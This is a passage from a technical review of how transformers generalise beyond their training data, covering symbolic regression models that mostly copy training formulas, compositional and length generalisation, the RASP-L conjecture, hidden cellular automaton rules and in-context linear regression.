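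The wrong answers were usually valid programs. Only about 20 to 26 of every 1,000 test cases failed because of invalid syntax. For many unsolved tasks, the outputs of the model's best attempt were close to the correct ones, with a mean squared error between about 0.001 and 0.01. Voigt and colleagues call these attempts near misses, but a familiar program can follow a new curve closely without having the right structure.

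### How often the written formula is new

Sato and Sato measured how often this happens by comparing the model's outputs with its training set. In their simplified experiment, NeSymReS received 100 data points for each formula. The formulas combined +, −, sin, cos, tan and exp, with up to five variables. The model generated five candidate structures by beam search, with placeholders for the constants. A numerical method then fitted the constants, and the candidate that best matched the data was the answer.

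None of the 150 test formulas had a structure that appeared in training. Sato and Sato sorted the answers by structure and by fit, which they measured with R². R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average.

| Structure of the answer | R² above 0.99 | R² of 0.99 or less |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Copied from training | 17.6% | 79.5% |

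Sato and Sato repeated the experiment with three random seeds, so the table covers roughly 450 answers. About 18% of them fitted the data very well, and 96% of those had a copied structure, which leaves only about three answers with both a new structure and a very good fit. Counting every good fit as a new formula would overstate this number more than twentyfold.

Different structures represent different functions in this experiment, except when the fitted constants make them equal. Since sin(x + π/2) equals cos x, a copied structure with a sine can exactly match a target with a cosine. Some of the well-fitting copies may therefore be correct formulas, which would raise the model's accuracy but would not show that it can produce new structures.

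A high copying rate is also partly due to how much of the generator's output is already in the training set. Sato and Sato drew a second, unfiltered test set from the generator, and most of its formulas were already in the training set. A model that ignored the data and imitated the generator would therefore copy more than half the time. The actual rate was much higher, over 97%, even though every formula in the first test set required a new structure. The model also fitted the unfiltered formulas much better than those with new structures.

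The simplified model was trained for 1,000 passes over its 100,000 formulas, which might encourage memorisation. So Sato and Sato also tested transformer4sr, another formula-writing transformer, with ten operators, six variables and training sets of up to 1.5 million expressions. They gave it 300 formulas that were absent from training. As mentioned earlier, under 12% of its outputs were new with the largest training set, or under 6% without counting constants. Novelty was lower with 100,000 or 200,000 training expressions, but beyond a certain size, more data no longer helped much. Stopping training earlier made only a small difference, so copying is not just caused by training for too long.

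### Familiar formulas with unfamiliar inputs

A model that has learned a formula can also fail because the data it receives come from a range it has never seen. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-trained Symbolic Regression* with 144 formulas, most of them from physics. The formulas come from SRBench, a benchmark for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. The team gave each model 255 data points per formula and changed only the inputs at which they evaluated the formula.

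NeSymReS, for example, was trained on inputs between −10 and 10. The team drew the test inputs from this whole domain, from a smaller box within it, or from a box entirely outside it. An answer counted as a recovery if it differed from the true formula by at most a constant term or a constant factor.

The table also includes two methods that search for a formula from scratch each time, without training. PySR evolves a population of formulas, and exhaustive search tries small formulas systematically. TPSR combines the transformer E2E with a tree search. The last two rows show a transformer that the team itself trained, with and without standardised inputs.

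| Method | Whole training domain | Smaller box inside it | Box outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 31% | 24% | 4% |
| SymFormer | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| transformer4sr | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| E2E | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TPSR | 35% | 32% | 6% |
| PySR | 45% | 44% | 40% |
| Exhaustive search | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Own transformer, raw inputs | 35% | 37% | 9% |
| Own transformer, standardised inputs | 23% | 26% | 23% |

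PySR serves as a rough control for difficulty. It recovered 40% of the formulas from data in the outside boxes, so that data still contained enough information to identify many of them. NeSymReS's recovery rate fell by 27 points, compared with 5 for PySR. The overall comparison puts NeSymReS at a disadvantage because it handles at most three variables, while SRBench includes formulas with up to ten. On a subset with fewer variables, NeSymReS recovered 62% of the formulas from data across its whole training domain, but only 8% from data in the outside boxes.

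Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026), in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment*, confirm that existing neural models still perform worse on real, noisy data than genetic programming, the family of methods that includes PySR. They attribute this to the training rather than the general approach, and propose more realistic synthetic data as part of the fix.

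Results for the team's own transformer support the view that training matters a great deal. The model was normally trained on a systematic list of small, distinct expressions. When the team replaced these with randomly generated trees, recovery in the training domain fell from 35% to 3%.

The sampling of the training inputs mattered just as much. A model trained only on points spread evenly over the whole domain also recovered 35% when tested on such points, but 0% when the test points came from a smaller box inside the domain. Each test point was within the training range, but the model's input is the whole set of points. Suppose the box covers half the range of one variable. If 255 points are drawn uniformly at random from the whole range, the chance that they all fall in that half is 2⁻²⁵⁵, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Such a set is formally inside the training support, but it will effectively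 never appear in training.

### What standardising the inputs changes

Standardising the inputs, as the behavioural embedding does with outputs, puts data from any range on a similar scale. Like the change of coordinates in the sine example, this can make an unfamiliar input resemble the training data. The transformer with standardised inputs recovered 23% of the formulas from the outside boxes, compared with 9% with raw inputs. Voigt and colleagues also moved the data away from the training domain in steps. Recovery with raw inputs dropped almost to zero at the first step, while recovery with standardised inputs stayed fairly stable.

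However, recovery in the training domain fell from 35% to 23%, so the disappearance of the gap overstates the benefit, which is the 14-point gain outside that domain. When the points were sampled from a bell curve instead of evenly, a gap remained, with 25% recovery in the training domain and 17% outside it.

Standardisation helps only with some formulas. If the inputs lie between 50 and 150, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of about 29, then x = 29z + 100, where z is the standardised input. The function x² becomes (29z + 100)², which is still a parabola. But sin x goes through about 16 full waves in this range, compared with about 3 between −10 and 10, so its standardised curve looks unlike anything from training. Accordingly, the model recovered products, quotients and simple powers both inside and outside the training domain, but recovered formulas with sines or cosines,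 and some more complicated fractions, only inside it.

### Good fit without the right formula

E2E never recovered a formula, yet its average R² on new points from the same range as its data was between 0.56 and 0.60 in all three conditions. Voigt and colleagues suspected that this was because its formulas were flexible enough to fit almost anything. They took the structure of E2E's formula for one two-variable physics problem and refitted its 12 constants to other two-variable problems, which gave an average R² of 0.989. A cubic polynomial with 10 constants did slightly better, at 0.996.

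This is a stronger version of the problem in Sato and Sato's experiment. A flexible structure can fit a formula it does not resemble, so an excellent fit on data from the same range is weak evidence that a model has found the right structure. The difference between fitting the data and finding the structure appears on data from another range, where E2E's average R² was only 0.30 to 0.39.

### Formulas that were in the training data and formulas that were not

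Voigt and colleagues trained their own transformer, so they knew exactly which formulas it had seen and could test interpolation by comparing those with unseen formulas from the same generator. The largest version, with 16 decoder layers and 86 million parameters, recovered 15% of the seen formulas and 13% of the unseen ones. The small difference suggests that having seen the exact formula helped only a little.

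The results look different for 119 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The model recovered about 62% of the formulas that were in its training data (38 of about 61), but only about 14% of those that were not (8 of about 58). These counts are inferred from three reported figures. About 51% of the 119 formulas were in the training data, as were 82.6% of the recovered ones, and the team marks eight recovered formulas as absent from training, which implies that the model recovered 46 in total.

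The team attributes the 82.6% to memorisation, but the small difference in the interpolation test suggests another cause. The training set came from a systematic list of small expressions with at most one constant, so physics formulas missing from it are probably missing because they are larger or need more constants. In that case, the split holds out a region rather than individual instances, and the missing formulas may also be harder. A fair comparison would need seen and unseen physics formulas of the same size.

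Recovery of the Feynman formulas rose from 34% to 50% as the training set grew from 1 to 16 million expressions, and from 40% to 49% as the number of decoder layers rose from 1 to 16. The gain from more data may come partly from the same overlap, because a larger training set can include more of the test formulas. The effect of depth is easier to interpret, because recovery of unseen formulas from the generator also rose, from 9% to 13%. Recovery of training formulas rose from 11% to 15%, so the gap between the two stayed at 2 percentage points.

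### Recognising the data and writing the answer

The program and symbolic regression experiments tested different kinds of novelty, so their results need not conflict. In the program experiment, x always lay between −10 and 10, so a function with new behaviour only produced unfamiliar outputs at familiar inputs, and this did not lower the score. In the symbolic regression experiment, inputs from a new range almost eliminated recovery, even when the formula was familiar. Standardisation recovered part of the loss without adding new formulas to the training set, so much of the failure came from recognising the data rather than writing the formula. PySR avoids this problem because it does not learn to recognise data in advance.

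Sato and Sato's model mostly copied structures from its training data even though its inputs came from the same ranges as in training, so unfamiliar input ranges don't explain its failure to write new ones. This result seems to conflict with the program experiment, where the model solved 13.0% of the tasks outside the syntactic boundary. However, Voigt and colleagues accepted equivalent programs, and when they removed all equivalents from the universe, the score outside fell to 0.2%. Many of the original successes may therefore have been familiar programs that happened to compute the right function. The rerun also had a smaller training set and harder tests, which could account for much of the fall, so the copying explanation remains a hypothesis until someone checks how many of the correct answers were copies.

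These models do more than copy. The symbolic regression model recovered eight physics formulas that it had not trained on, including the distance between two points in a plane, √((x₁ − x₀)² + (x₃ − x₂)²), which it had to assemble from familiar operators. Voigt and colleagues do not report how similar the closest training formula was, so it is unclear how far the model had to go beyond its training data.

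## Can transformers go beyond the combinations, depths and lengths they were trained on?

Researchers hold out one structural feature at a time, such as a combination of known functions, a level of nesting or a length, because a boundary based on distance does not show which features the model has never seen. Transformers score zero on some of these tests and almost 100% on others, and changing how the model writes its answer is sometimes enough to move the score from one extreme to the other.

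### New combinations

The datasets SCAN, CFQ and COGS, which pair sentences with action sequences, database queries and logical formulas respectively, made new combinations a standard test. Early results were poor, and Cheng (2025) recounts in *Beyond Memorization* that recurrent networks, an older architecture, did very badly on SCAN's longer sequences. *\*-CFQ* (2020) reports that more training data kept improving results on the kind of new combinations CFQ tests, but that these combinations stayed difficult at every training size. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found in 2022 that fine-tuning larger pretrained models on such tasks either didn't improve results or made them worse.

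Some of the low scores on SCAN and COGS came from stopping errors and variable numbering, as explained earlier. More recent experiments avoid these problems with simpler tasks, in which the prompt lists the functions to apply. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, the prompt names up to five functions, followed by six symbols. Each function either replaces symbols according to a fixed one-to-one table or rearranges them. There are five slots, and each has four functions of its own plus the identity, which changes nothing. This gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of functions if every function stays in its own slot, and 21⁵, or about 4 million, if any function can go in any slot.

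After training on a small number of function sequences, the transformers could carry out far more new ones. They generalised better when they wrote down each function's result before applying the next function. To apply f and then g, such a model writes f's output and applies g to it. It may have learned both steps in training even if f and g never occurred together. A model trained only on final outputs can fit the training data with a separate table of inputs and outputs for each sequence, but those tables don't help with a new sequence.

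In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) explain why models of this second kind, which they call direct models, sometimes seem to generalise anyway. The paper's functions include "filter", which keeps only the vowels of a string, "mode", which returns its most frequent letter, and "sort". Applying filter, then mode, then sort to "banana" gives "a", and so does applying mode, then sort, then filter. The two orders agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, so a model that learned one of them can often answer correctly for the other.

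To remove this shortcut, Pruthi and colleagues ran every sequence on 1,000 inputs and linked any two that gave the same output on at least 1% of them. They put each connected group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The direct models' accuracy on new sequences fell to nearly zero. Models with twelve layers instead of three showed similar trends, so having too few layers probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

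This supports the copying explanation for the program-writing experiment. Pruthi and colleagues have cleaner evidence, because they varied the share of test sequences with an equivalent in the training data and found that this share strongly predicted accuracy.

Their other main factor, module coverage, also affects models that write intermediate results. It describes whether training shows each function in the positions and next to the neighbours that it has in the test. They measure the mismatch in positions as

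D_pos = (1/k) Σ KL(test distribution at position j ‖ training distribution at position j),

where k is the number of positions and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Suppose there are two functions, and each comes first in half of the test sequences. If one of them comes first in only 10% of the training sequences, the divergence at that position is 0.51. At 1% it is 1.61, and if the function never comes first in training, it is infinite. The measure thus covers both density shifts and support shifts. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, so writing out the steps helps only if training has shown those steps in similar contexts.

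Variety also matters for images, and a larger dataset that repeats the same combinations does not provide it. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports accuracy drops of 27% to 95% on unseen combinations in basic settings. The drops shrank when the researchers increased the number of values each concept could take without enlarging the dataset. If a network's internal representation adds a separate contribution for each concept, as in the earlier example where f(a₂, b₂) = 10, two combinations per concept value are enough for perfect generalisation.

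### New tree shapes and deeper recursion

Processing deeper structures takes more sequential steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of these steps before it outputs a token.

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, trained small transformers to list the nodes of binary trees. A pre-order traversal lists each root before its subtrees, while an in-order traversal lists it between them. For a tree with a at its root, c on the left and t on the right, pre-order gives a, c, t and in-order gives c, a, t. They trained the models on 20,000 trees of depth 5 or 6 and tested them on 1,000 trees with new shapes but the same depths. The models succeeded at pre-order traversal and failed completely at in-order traversal.

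The input format explains the difference. It already lists the nodes in pre-order, with brackets and empty leaves in between, so for pre-order traversal the model only has to copy the letters and skip everything else. In-order traversal also requires finding where each left subtree ends. The model's attention patterns confirmed that it solved the pre-order task this way, so its success on new shapes is weak evidence that it understood trees.

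Zhang and colleagues also trained models to add 1 to a binary number. The recursion is the carry, and its depth is the number of ones at the end, so 1011 becomes 1100 after two carries. The models learned a shortcut in which they copied everything before the last zero, changed that zero to a 1 and wrote zeros after it. This fails for numbers without a zero, such as 111, whose successor is 1000. The models got all of these wrong, usually by writing one zero too few.

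Such numbers are extremely rare in training, because only 17 of the numbers from 1 to 131,072 consist entirely of ones in binary. Adding extra copies of them to the training data improved the results considerably and hardly affected other numbers, so part of the failure came from a lack of examples rather than from depth itself.

The order in which the models wrote the digits also mattered. When they wrote the last digit first, they could write zeros until they had written a 1, then copy the rest. Training only on short carries reduced these models' accuracy only a little, while some models that wrote the first digit first lost much more.

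### Larger computational graphs

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changes to the architecture help with larger problems. The models received equations that form a graph, in which some variables depend on others. For example, if a = 20, b = 2 and c = 6, then d = a + b = 22 and e = b + c = 8. Another variable, f, might be d × e = 176, which becomes 15 because all arithmetic is modulo 23. The training graphs had up to 32 variables and the test graphs up to 128. A graph counted as solved only if every value was correct.

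Transformers that gave all the values directly failed on all but small graphs, even within the training range. Those that wrote out each calculation solved nearly all graphs with up to 32 variables and did well at about 40, but their accuracy dropped rapidly beyond that. A constant error rate would not produce such a drop. If errors are independent, a model that solves 99% of graphs with 32 variables should solve 0.99⁴, or 96%, of those with 128.

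Altabaa and colleagues made four changes:

1. The model applies the same block of layers repeatedly, and the number of repetitions grows with the depth of the graph.
2. Training checks the values after every repetition. At repetition t, the penalty covers all variables at depth t or less, so the total is Σ_t Σ_{i: depth(i) ≤ t} ℓ(prediction for i at t, correct value of i), where ℓ is the usual token penalty.
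3. After each repetition, the model converts its internal vectors into definite symbols, such as the number 15, and turns these back into vectors. This removes small inaccuracies before they can build up.
4. During training, random errors in the intermediate values teach the model to correct mistakes.

With the first two changes, the model did better than the one that wrote out its calculations, but its accuracy slowly declined as the graphs grew. Adding the third improved accuracy significantly, and with all four the model solved nearly all graphs of every size up to 128. An analysis of a version without error correction found that one layer copied the names of the variables in an equation, the next used those names to look up their values, and the last part did the arithmetic. This procedure works in a graph of any size, which helps explain why the model did well on larger graphs.

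The result shows that a transformer can learn a procedure that works on graphs four times as large as those in training. However, the researchers supplied much of the procedure through a training penalty that specifies which variables the model should solve at each repetition. Larger graphs also have longer descriptions and are often deeper, so the experiment does not separate the effects of depth and length.

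### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose a way to predict which tasks a transformer can extend to longer inputs. They use RASP, a programming language whose operations match what transformer layers can do, such as applying a function at every position or combining information from earlier positions. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their simplified version, RASP-L, also forbids most arithmetic on positions. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't find the middle of a sequence by halving its length.

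According to their conjecture, a transformer that has fully learned a task will probably generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- One transformer can compute the correct next token for inputs of every length.
- A short RASP-L program can do so too.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

Counting meets these conditions. Given 2 and 5, the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A program can look up the last number written, stop if it equals the end number and otherwise write the next number. This rule works for every length. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly at length 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalise, which fits the third condition.

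The conjecture predicts failure for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. One method updates the answer after every symbol, which requires a loop. Another counts the 1s and checks whether the count is even, but the model would have to do this for counts larger than any in training. On strings at least five symbols longer than those in training, accuracy was no better than chance.

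Zhou and colleagues made parity learnable by changing the format. They labelled each position with an extra symbol, called an index hint, and trained the model to write the running answer after every 1, so each new token requires only one update. The table compares results with and without such changes.

| Task | Short RASP-L program found? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | yes | Nearly perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
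| Copying symbols that are all different | yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copying a sequence of two repeated symbols | no | Failure |
| Parity, answer only | no | Chance level |
| Parity with index hints and running answers | yes | Most runs perfect at length 50 after training beyond 35 |
| Addition in the usual format | no | Chance level |
| Addition with index hints, last digit first | yes | Most runs perfect at 50 digits after training beyond 40 |

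Writing the last digit first helps with addition, as it does with binary numbers, because the model can read off the carry from what it has just written. Addition in the usual order with index hints has a longer program, and the model generalised to long carries in this format only after the researchers balanced the training data to include carries of every length.

These results fit the conjecture well, but they cover a small set of hand-picked tasks. Failing to find a short program also does not prove that none exists.

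### Tests on automatically generated tasks

Cheng tested the conjecture more broadly by generating 1,382 tasks from combinations of RASP-L operations. Each task turns a binary sequence into another of the same length. Cheng trained transformers on 137 of these tasks and found that their average accuracy on longer sequences was almost zero, so Cheng concluded that the conjecture does not hold.

Part of the failure came from stopping. When the researcher supplied the correct output length, about 13% of the cases turned out to have the right content. The clearest example is finding the most frequent symbol in a sequence:

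| Required answer | Accuracy at lengths 41–50 | Accuracy at lengths 91–100 |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol once | 98% | 92% |
| The symbol repeated to match the input's length | 0% | 0% |
| The same repeated answer, with the correct length supplied | 93% | 90% |

Stopping does not explain the other 87% of cases, but many of them may not contradict the conjecture. Zhou and colleagues require a short program for the next token, while Cheng's programs compute the whole output sequence at once. For example, copying a binary sequence is the simplest possible program in Cheng's system because it just returns the input. But to copy one token at a time, a model has to find the matching position in the input, which RASP-L does not allow when symbols repeat. A model that fails to copy binary sequences is therefore evidence against the conjecture in Cheng's test, even though the original study would count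 it as support.

Cheng also kept the tasks with the most varied outputs, and these probably need such position matching more often than others. The program code in the thesis also lets each position use information from later positions, which RASP-L forbids. The thesis is inconsistent about the training lengths. Its experiments chapter gives 21 to 30, but in its results the training range is lengths up to 20.

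Cheng inserted different English words into the sequences as markers, which should have made it easier to find the right position, but accuracy did not improve. This suggests that position matching was not the only problem. However, the words came in random order, so a model could not work out the next marker from the current one. The thesis shows that having a short program for the whole output is not enough for length generalisation, but it leaves the original conjecture about next tokens largely untested.

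### Longer plans with more objects

Researchers can prove such predictions using C-RASP, a related language whose programs can count how often something has occurred and compare the counts. Earlier theoretical work showed that, under an idealised model of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task with a suitable C-RASP program. Researchers can also prove that a task has no such program, as they have for parity.

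*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends this theory to inputs with more objects as well as more steps. The models take a starting state, a plan and a goal as input and predict whether the plan works. In one domain, actions put coloured balls into bags or remove them. Whether counting is enough to verify a plan depends on whether the domain allows redundant actions.

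Suppose a bag starts without a red ball, and a plan may add one only when the bag has none and remove it only when it is there. The bag then contains a red ball exactly when there has been one more addition than removals. If redundant actions are allowed but have no effect, a plan can add a red ball twice and then remove it once. There is still one more addition than removals, but the bag has no red ball. The model therefore has to find the last relevant action instead of counting, which C-RASP cannot express in general.

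Sarrof and colleagues trained transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the version without redundant actions but declined with plan length in the version that allowed them. The same difference appeared when they increased the number of objects while keeping the plan length at 100, and when they increased the length while keeping the number of objects fixed. Errors in deciding when to stop generating cannot explain the difference, because the model answers with a single verdict.

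They also tested Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. A light's state depends on whether the number of relevant presses is even or odd, so the task involves parity. Accuracy was at chance when each light had a single action, but the models generalised perfectly when each light had a separate action for every possible state of the light and its neighbours. Each of these actions specifies which of those lights are on before the press, so the model can check the plan by counting.

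The theory assumes that training shifts the object numbers by random amounts, so the model also learns the tokens for the higher numbers that new objects use. The theory therefore doesn't predict success with completely untrained tokens, which caused failures in the logic experiments described earlier.

### Which absence is hardest?

For an ordinary transformer that can write out its steps, greater depth is probably hardest, followed by greater length and then new combinations. Writing intermediate results turns a new combination into a series of familiar steps, if training covers those steps well. Some tasks, such as counting, also extend easily to greater lengths. Greater depth adds steps that depend on one another, and the clearest success with larger graphs required a new architecture and detailed supervision.

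This ranking is tentative because none of these experiments compares combinations, depth and length on the same task. Results also vary more within each kind of extrapolation than any clear difference between the kinds. Direct models score almost zero on new combinations without equivalents in training, while accuracy on parity rises from chance to nearly perfect when the format changes. The measured advantage of length over depth is sometimes small. Addition extended from just over 40 digits to 50, about the same proportion as the increase from 32 to 40 variables in the graph experiment.

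The categories also overlap. Parity is formally a test of length, but each additional symbol adds a step to the obvious method, so its difficulty may come from depth. The graph task could test combination, depth and length separately. Researchers could hold out one pairing of operations, increase the depth while keeping the number of variables at 32, and add variables without increasing the depth. Training the same model for all three tests, with a control model trained on the full range, would give a much firmer ranking.

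## When have transformers been right in a region they never saw?

Training data can contain a lot of information about a region without including a single example from it. In the experiments below, transformers used this indirect evidence to give correct answers in held-out regions. In one experiment, every method that relies on similarity to the training examples must fail.

### A hidden entry in an XOR table

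A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule. In Rule 150, a cell's next value is the XOR of its current value and those of its two neighbours, so it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three bits can form eight patterns, so a table with eight entries describes the whole rule.

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers to predict four consecutive updates of a row of 101 cells. One pattern appeared in the inputs, but Gray hid its outcome by excluding the model's prediction of the cell's next value from the training loss wherever the pattern occurred.

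Changing any one bit changes an XOR, so the patterns most similar to the hidden one all have the opposite outcome. If the hidden pattern is 111, whose outcome is 1, the other seven are:

| Patterns | Bits that differ from 111 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 011, 101, 110 | 1 | 0 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 000 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose a method predicts the hidden pattern's outcome by a weighted vote of these seven patterns, where a pattern that differs from the hidden one in d bits has weight w(d). The correct outcome gets 3w(2) votes, and the wrong one gets 3w(1) + w(3). If w(d) never increases with d, w(1) is at least as large as w(2), so the correct outcome cannot win. The same holds whichever pattern is hidden.

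Decision trees fail for a related reason. A tree groups patterns that share certain bits, and in any group with at least one free bit, the two outcomes are equally common. Removing the hidden pattern from its group leaves the correct outcome with one fewer example than the wrong one, so the tree predicts the wrong one. Gray also proves that two common statistical methods, Gaussian processes and kernel ridge regression, give the wrong answer.

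The proofs cover only methods that compare the patterns as given. A method that uses later rows can easily find the hidden outcome. Suppose part of a row is 0 1 1 1 0. After one update, the middle three cells are 0 1 0, where the 1 is the hidden outcome of 111. After the second update, the central cell is 1, because the visible outcome of 010 is 1. A model that wrongly predicts 0 for the hidden cell gets 0 0 0 after the first update, so it predicts 0 for the central cell after the second and is penalized.

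Gray used an equation solver to check whether the rows contain enough information to determine the hidden cells. One update was never enough, but two always were, with about 31 equations for 12.5 unknown cells on average. The real problem is even easier because all those cells have the same value, so a program could try 0 and 1 for the missing entry and keep whichever reproduces the later rows.

### How often the transformer found the missing entry

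A run counted as a success if the model was right at least 70% of the time when the hidden pattern occurred. After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all on two of the eight patterns. Gray trained longer for the other six, and after 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded.

The missing entry is a single bit, so a model that settled on 0 or 1 by chance would succeed in about half the runs. The results for individual patterns are better evidence than the total. All 40 runs with 001, 011, 100 or 110 hidden succeeded. Two of these patterns have outcome 1 and two have outcome 0, so a bias toward one value cannot explain these successes. With 000 or 111 hidden, only 7 of 20 runs succeeded.

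Another automaton, Rule D, shows why predicting several updates matters. It uses five cells, which makes 32 possible patterns, and Gray hid eight of them.

| Training on Rule D | Accuracy on the hidden patterns |
|---|---|
| One update | 63.1% |
| Four updates, with each prediction rounded to 0 or 1 before the next | 65.5% |
| Four updates, with unrounded probabilities passed on | 96.7% |

Always guessing the most common hidden outcome gives 62.5%, so the model trained on one update learned essentially nothing about the hidden patterns. No model could have learned them from that data, because a single update contains no information about the hidden outcomes. The proofs for Rule 150 do not apply to Rule D, where similar patterns often have the same outcome.

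Rounding leaves the information in the data but makes it harder for gradient descent to use. With unrounded probabilities, a small change in the hidden prediction slightly changes the next one, so the gradient shows which way to move. Even with rounding, 10 of 60 runs on a third automaton, Rule 30, found the missing entry when a vote of the three nearest patterns would have been wrong.

Accuracy also depends on the share of patterns hidden, though the limit varies by rule. With 14 of Rule D's 32 patterns hidden, accuracy was 99.8%, but with 16 hidden it dropped to 55.3%. On Rule G, which also uses five cells, accuracy was 97.1% with 24 of 32 hidden.

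### Inferring an unseen pair of operators

Gray's second experiment uses ordinary next-token training and requires the model to write out a calculation. The input is five whole numbers between 0 and 63, such as 42, 12, 18, 54 and 5. Two unknown operators turn the first three numbers into the fourth. In this example they are XOR and OR, applied to each binary digit, because (42 XOR 12) OR 18 = 54. The model has to repeat the calculation with the fifth number in place of the third, so the correct output is 42 XOR 12 = 38, followed by 38 OR 5 = 39.

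The seven operators form 49 ordered pairs. For each pair, Gray trained three models on the other 48. Both operators in the held-out pair still occurred in the same positions with other partners, so only their combination was missing from training.

The models solved an average of 41.8% of the problems with the held-out pair across the 49 pairs, and the averages for individual pairs ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%. Nearest neighbours and a simple neural network scored zero on every pair, and kernel ridge regression, the best of these baselines, averaged 4.3%. The models did better than these methods, but they were only about half as accurate as on problems with familiar pairs, where they solved 88% to 94%.

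A stronger baseline works out a table for each operator from the training examples, then tries all 49 pairs. It solved at least 99% of the problems on each of the seven pairs for which Gray lists the baseline's scores. The training data therefore contained almost all the information needed, but the transformers used only part of it.

Writing out intermediate results helped, as it did with the function sequences in the previous section. On four pairs Gray studied in detail, average accuracy fell from 53% to 21% when the models named only the operators.

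Gray kept the checkpoint with the best score on an evaluation set and measured accuracy on a separate test set, but does not say whether the evaluation set included the held-out pair. If it did, these scores have the selection problem described earlier and may be too high. The models' advantage over the baselines probably still reflects some real ability, because selection cannot create an ability that no checkpoint has.

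### Linear functions from part of a sphere

In the next experiment, the training region is a cap on a sphere, the same shape as the training region in the syntactic program split. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions

y = w·x + noise,

where x and w are lists of ten numbers and w has length one. The model sees a series of up to 50 inputs x with their values y, all from the same function, and predicts the value for each new input. It never receives w and has to infer the function from the examples, which is known as in-context learning.

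The possible vectors w form the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. Goddard and colleagues trained twelve models, each only on vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction v, with φ ranging from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They tested each model on narrow bands of vectors at increasing angles from v.

Models trained on small caps did well inside the cap and badly outside it. When the training cap was about 120° or larger, error was low and similar in every band, including the 175° to 180° band. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the values moved this transition to about 135°. The cap angles were 15° apart, so the transition's exact position is uncertain. The number of layers did not affect the transition, but the number of training functions did, and models that saw only a few different functions failed even inside the cap.

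### Why an optimal predictor would stay near the cap

Goddard and colleagues compare the transformers with an optimal Bayesian predictor, which knows that training functions come from the cap. To make the smallest expected error, this predictor averages all possible vectors w, each weighted by how well it explains the examples:

ŵ = ∫ w p(w) p(examples | w) dw / ∫ p(w) p(examples | w) dw.

p(w) is zero outside the cap, so vectors there don't contribute to the average, however well they fit. ŵ must therefore lie in the cap's convex hull, which also includes points inside the sphere. Goddard and colleagues state that ŵ must lie in the cap itself, which is not strictly correct, but the predictor still cannot reach a held-out function.

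With φ = 120°, every vector in the cap satisfies w·v ≥ cos 120° = −0.5, and so does every average of such vectors. A function at 175° has w·v = −0.996, so a model that could only average vectors from the cap would miss it by at least 0.496. Its expected squared error would be at least 0.496², or about 0.25. Goddard and colleagues count an error as low only if it is below 0.04 when they map the conditions under which models extrapolate.

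They conclude that the transformers extrapolate because the models do not fit the optimal solution for the training distribution. This argument holds only with noise. Without noise, no function in the cap can fit 50 examples from a held-out function, so both integrals in the formula are zero and the optimal prediction is undefined. A model could then match the Bayesian predictor on every possible training input and still extrapolate.

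With noise, the optimal Bayesian prediction is defined everywhere, so a model that extrapolates must depart from it. For φ = 135° and a function at 175°, the closest function in the cap typically makes the observed values about 10²⁰ times less probable than the true function does. The training distribution will practically never produce such examples, so training hardly penalises a model for departing from the Bayesian prediction on them.

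Models trained on wide caps behaved much like ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting linear function without using information about the cap. Models trained on small caps beat least squares when they had few examples, but only inside the cap. Specialising improved their training score but made extrapolation worse. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a theoretical model.

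Specialisation may also take more data than the general solution. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses documents in which each topic gives the possible tokens different probabilities. The general solution estimates a token's probability from the document alone, as

(number of times it has occurred + 1) / (tokens so far + vocabulary size).

With a vocabulary of 32, a token that has occurred 3 times in 10 is given a probability of (3 + 1)/(10 + 32), or about 0.10, whether or not the topic is new. Transformers learned this rule early. They learned the solution tailored to the training topics only once there were more training tokens than parameters describing those topics. In such a setting, more training data can make a model worse on new topics.

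### How much of the sphere is held out?

An angle of 120° out of 180° sounds like two thirds of the sphere, but in ten dimensions it covers far more. Vectors at angle θ from the centre of the cap form a smaller sphere with radius sin θ, whose size is proportional to sin⁸ θ. The cap's share is therefore

∫₀^φ sin⁸ θ dθ / ∫₀^π sin⁸ θ dθ.

In three dimensions, the corresponding share is (1 − cos φ)/2.

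| Angle φ | Share of the sphere in ten dimensions | Share in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 14.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
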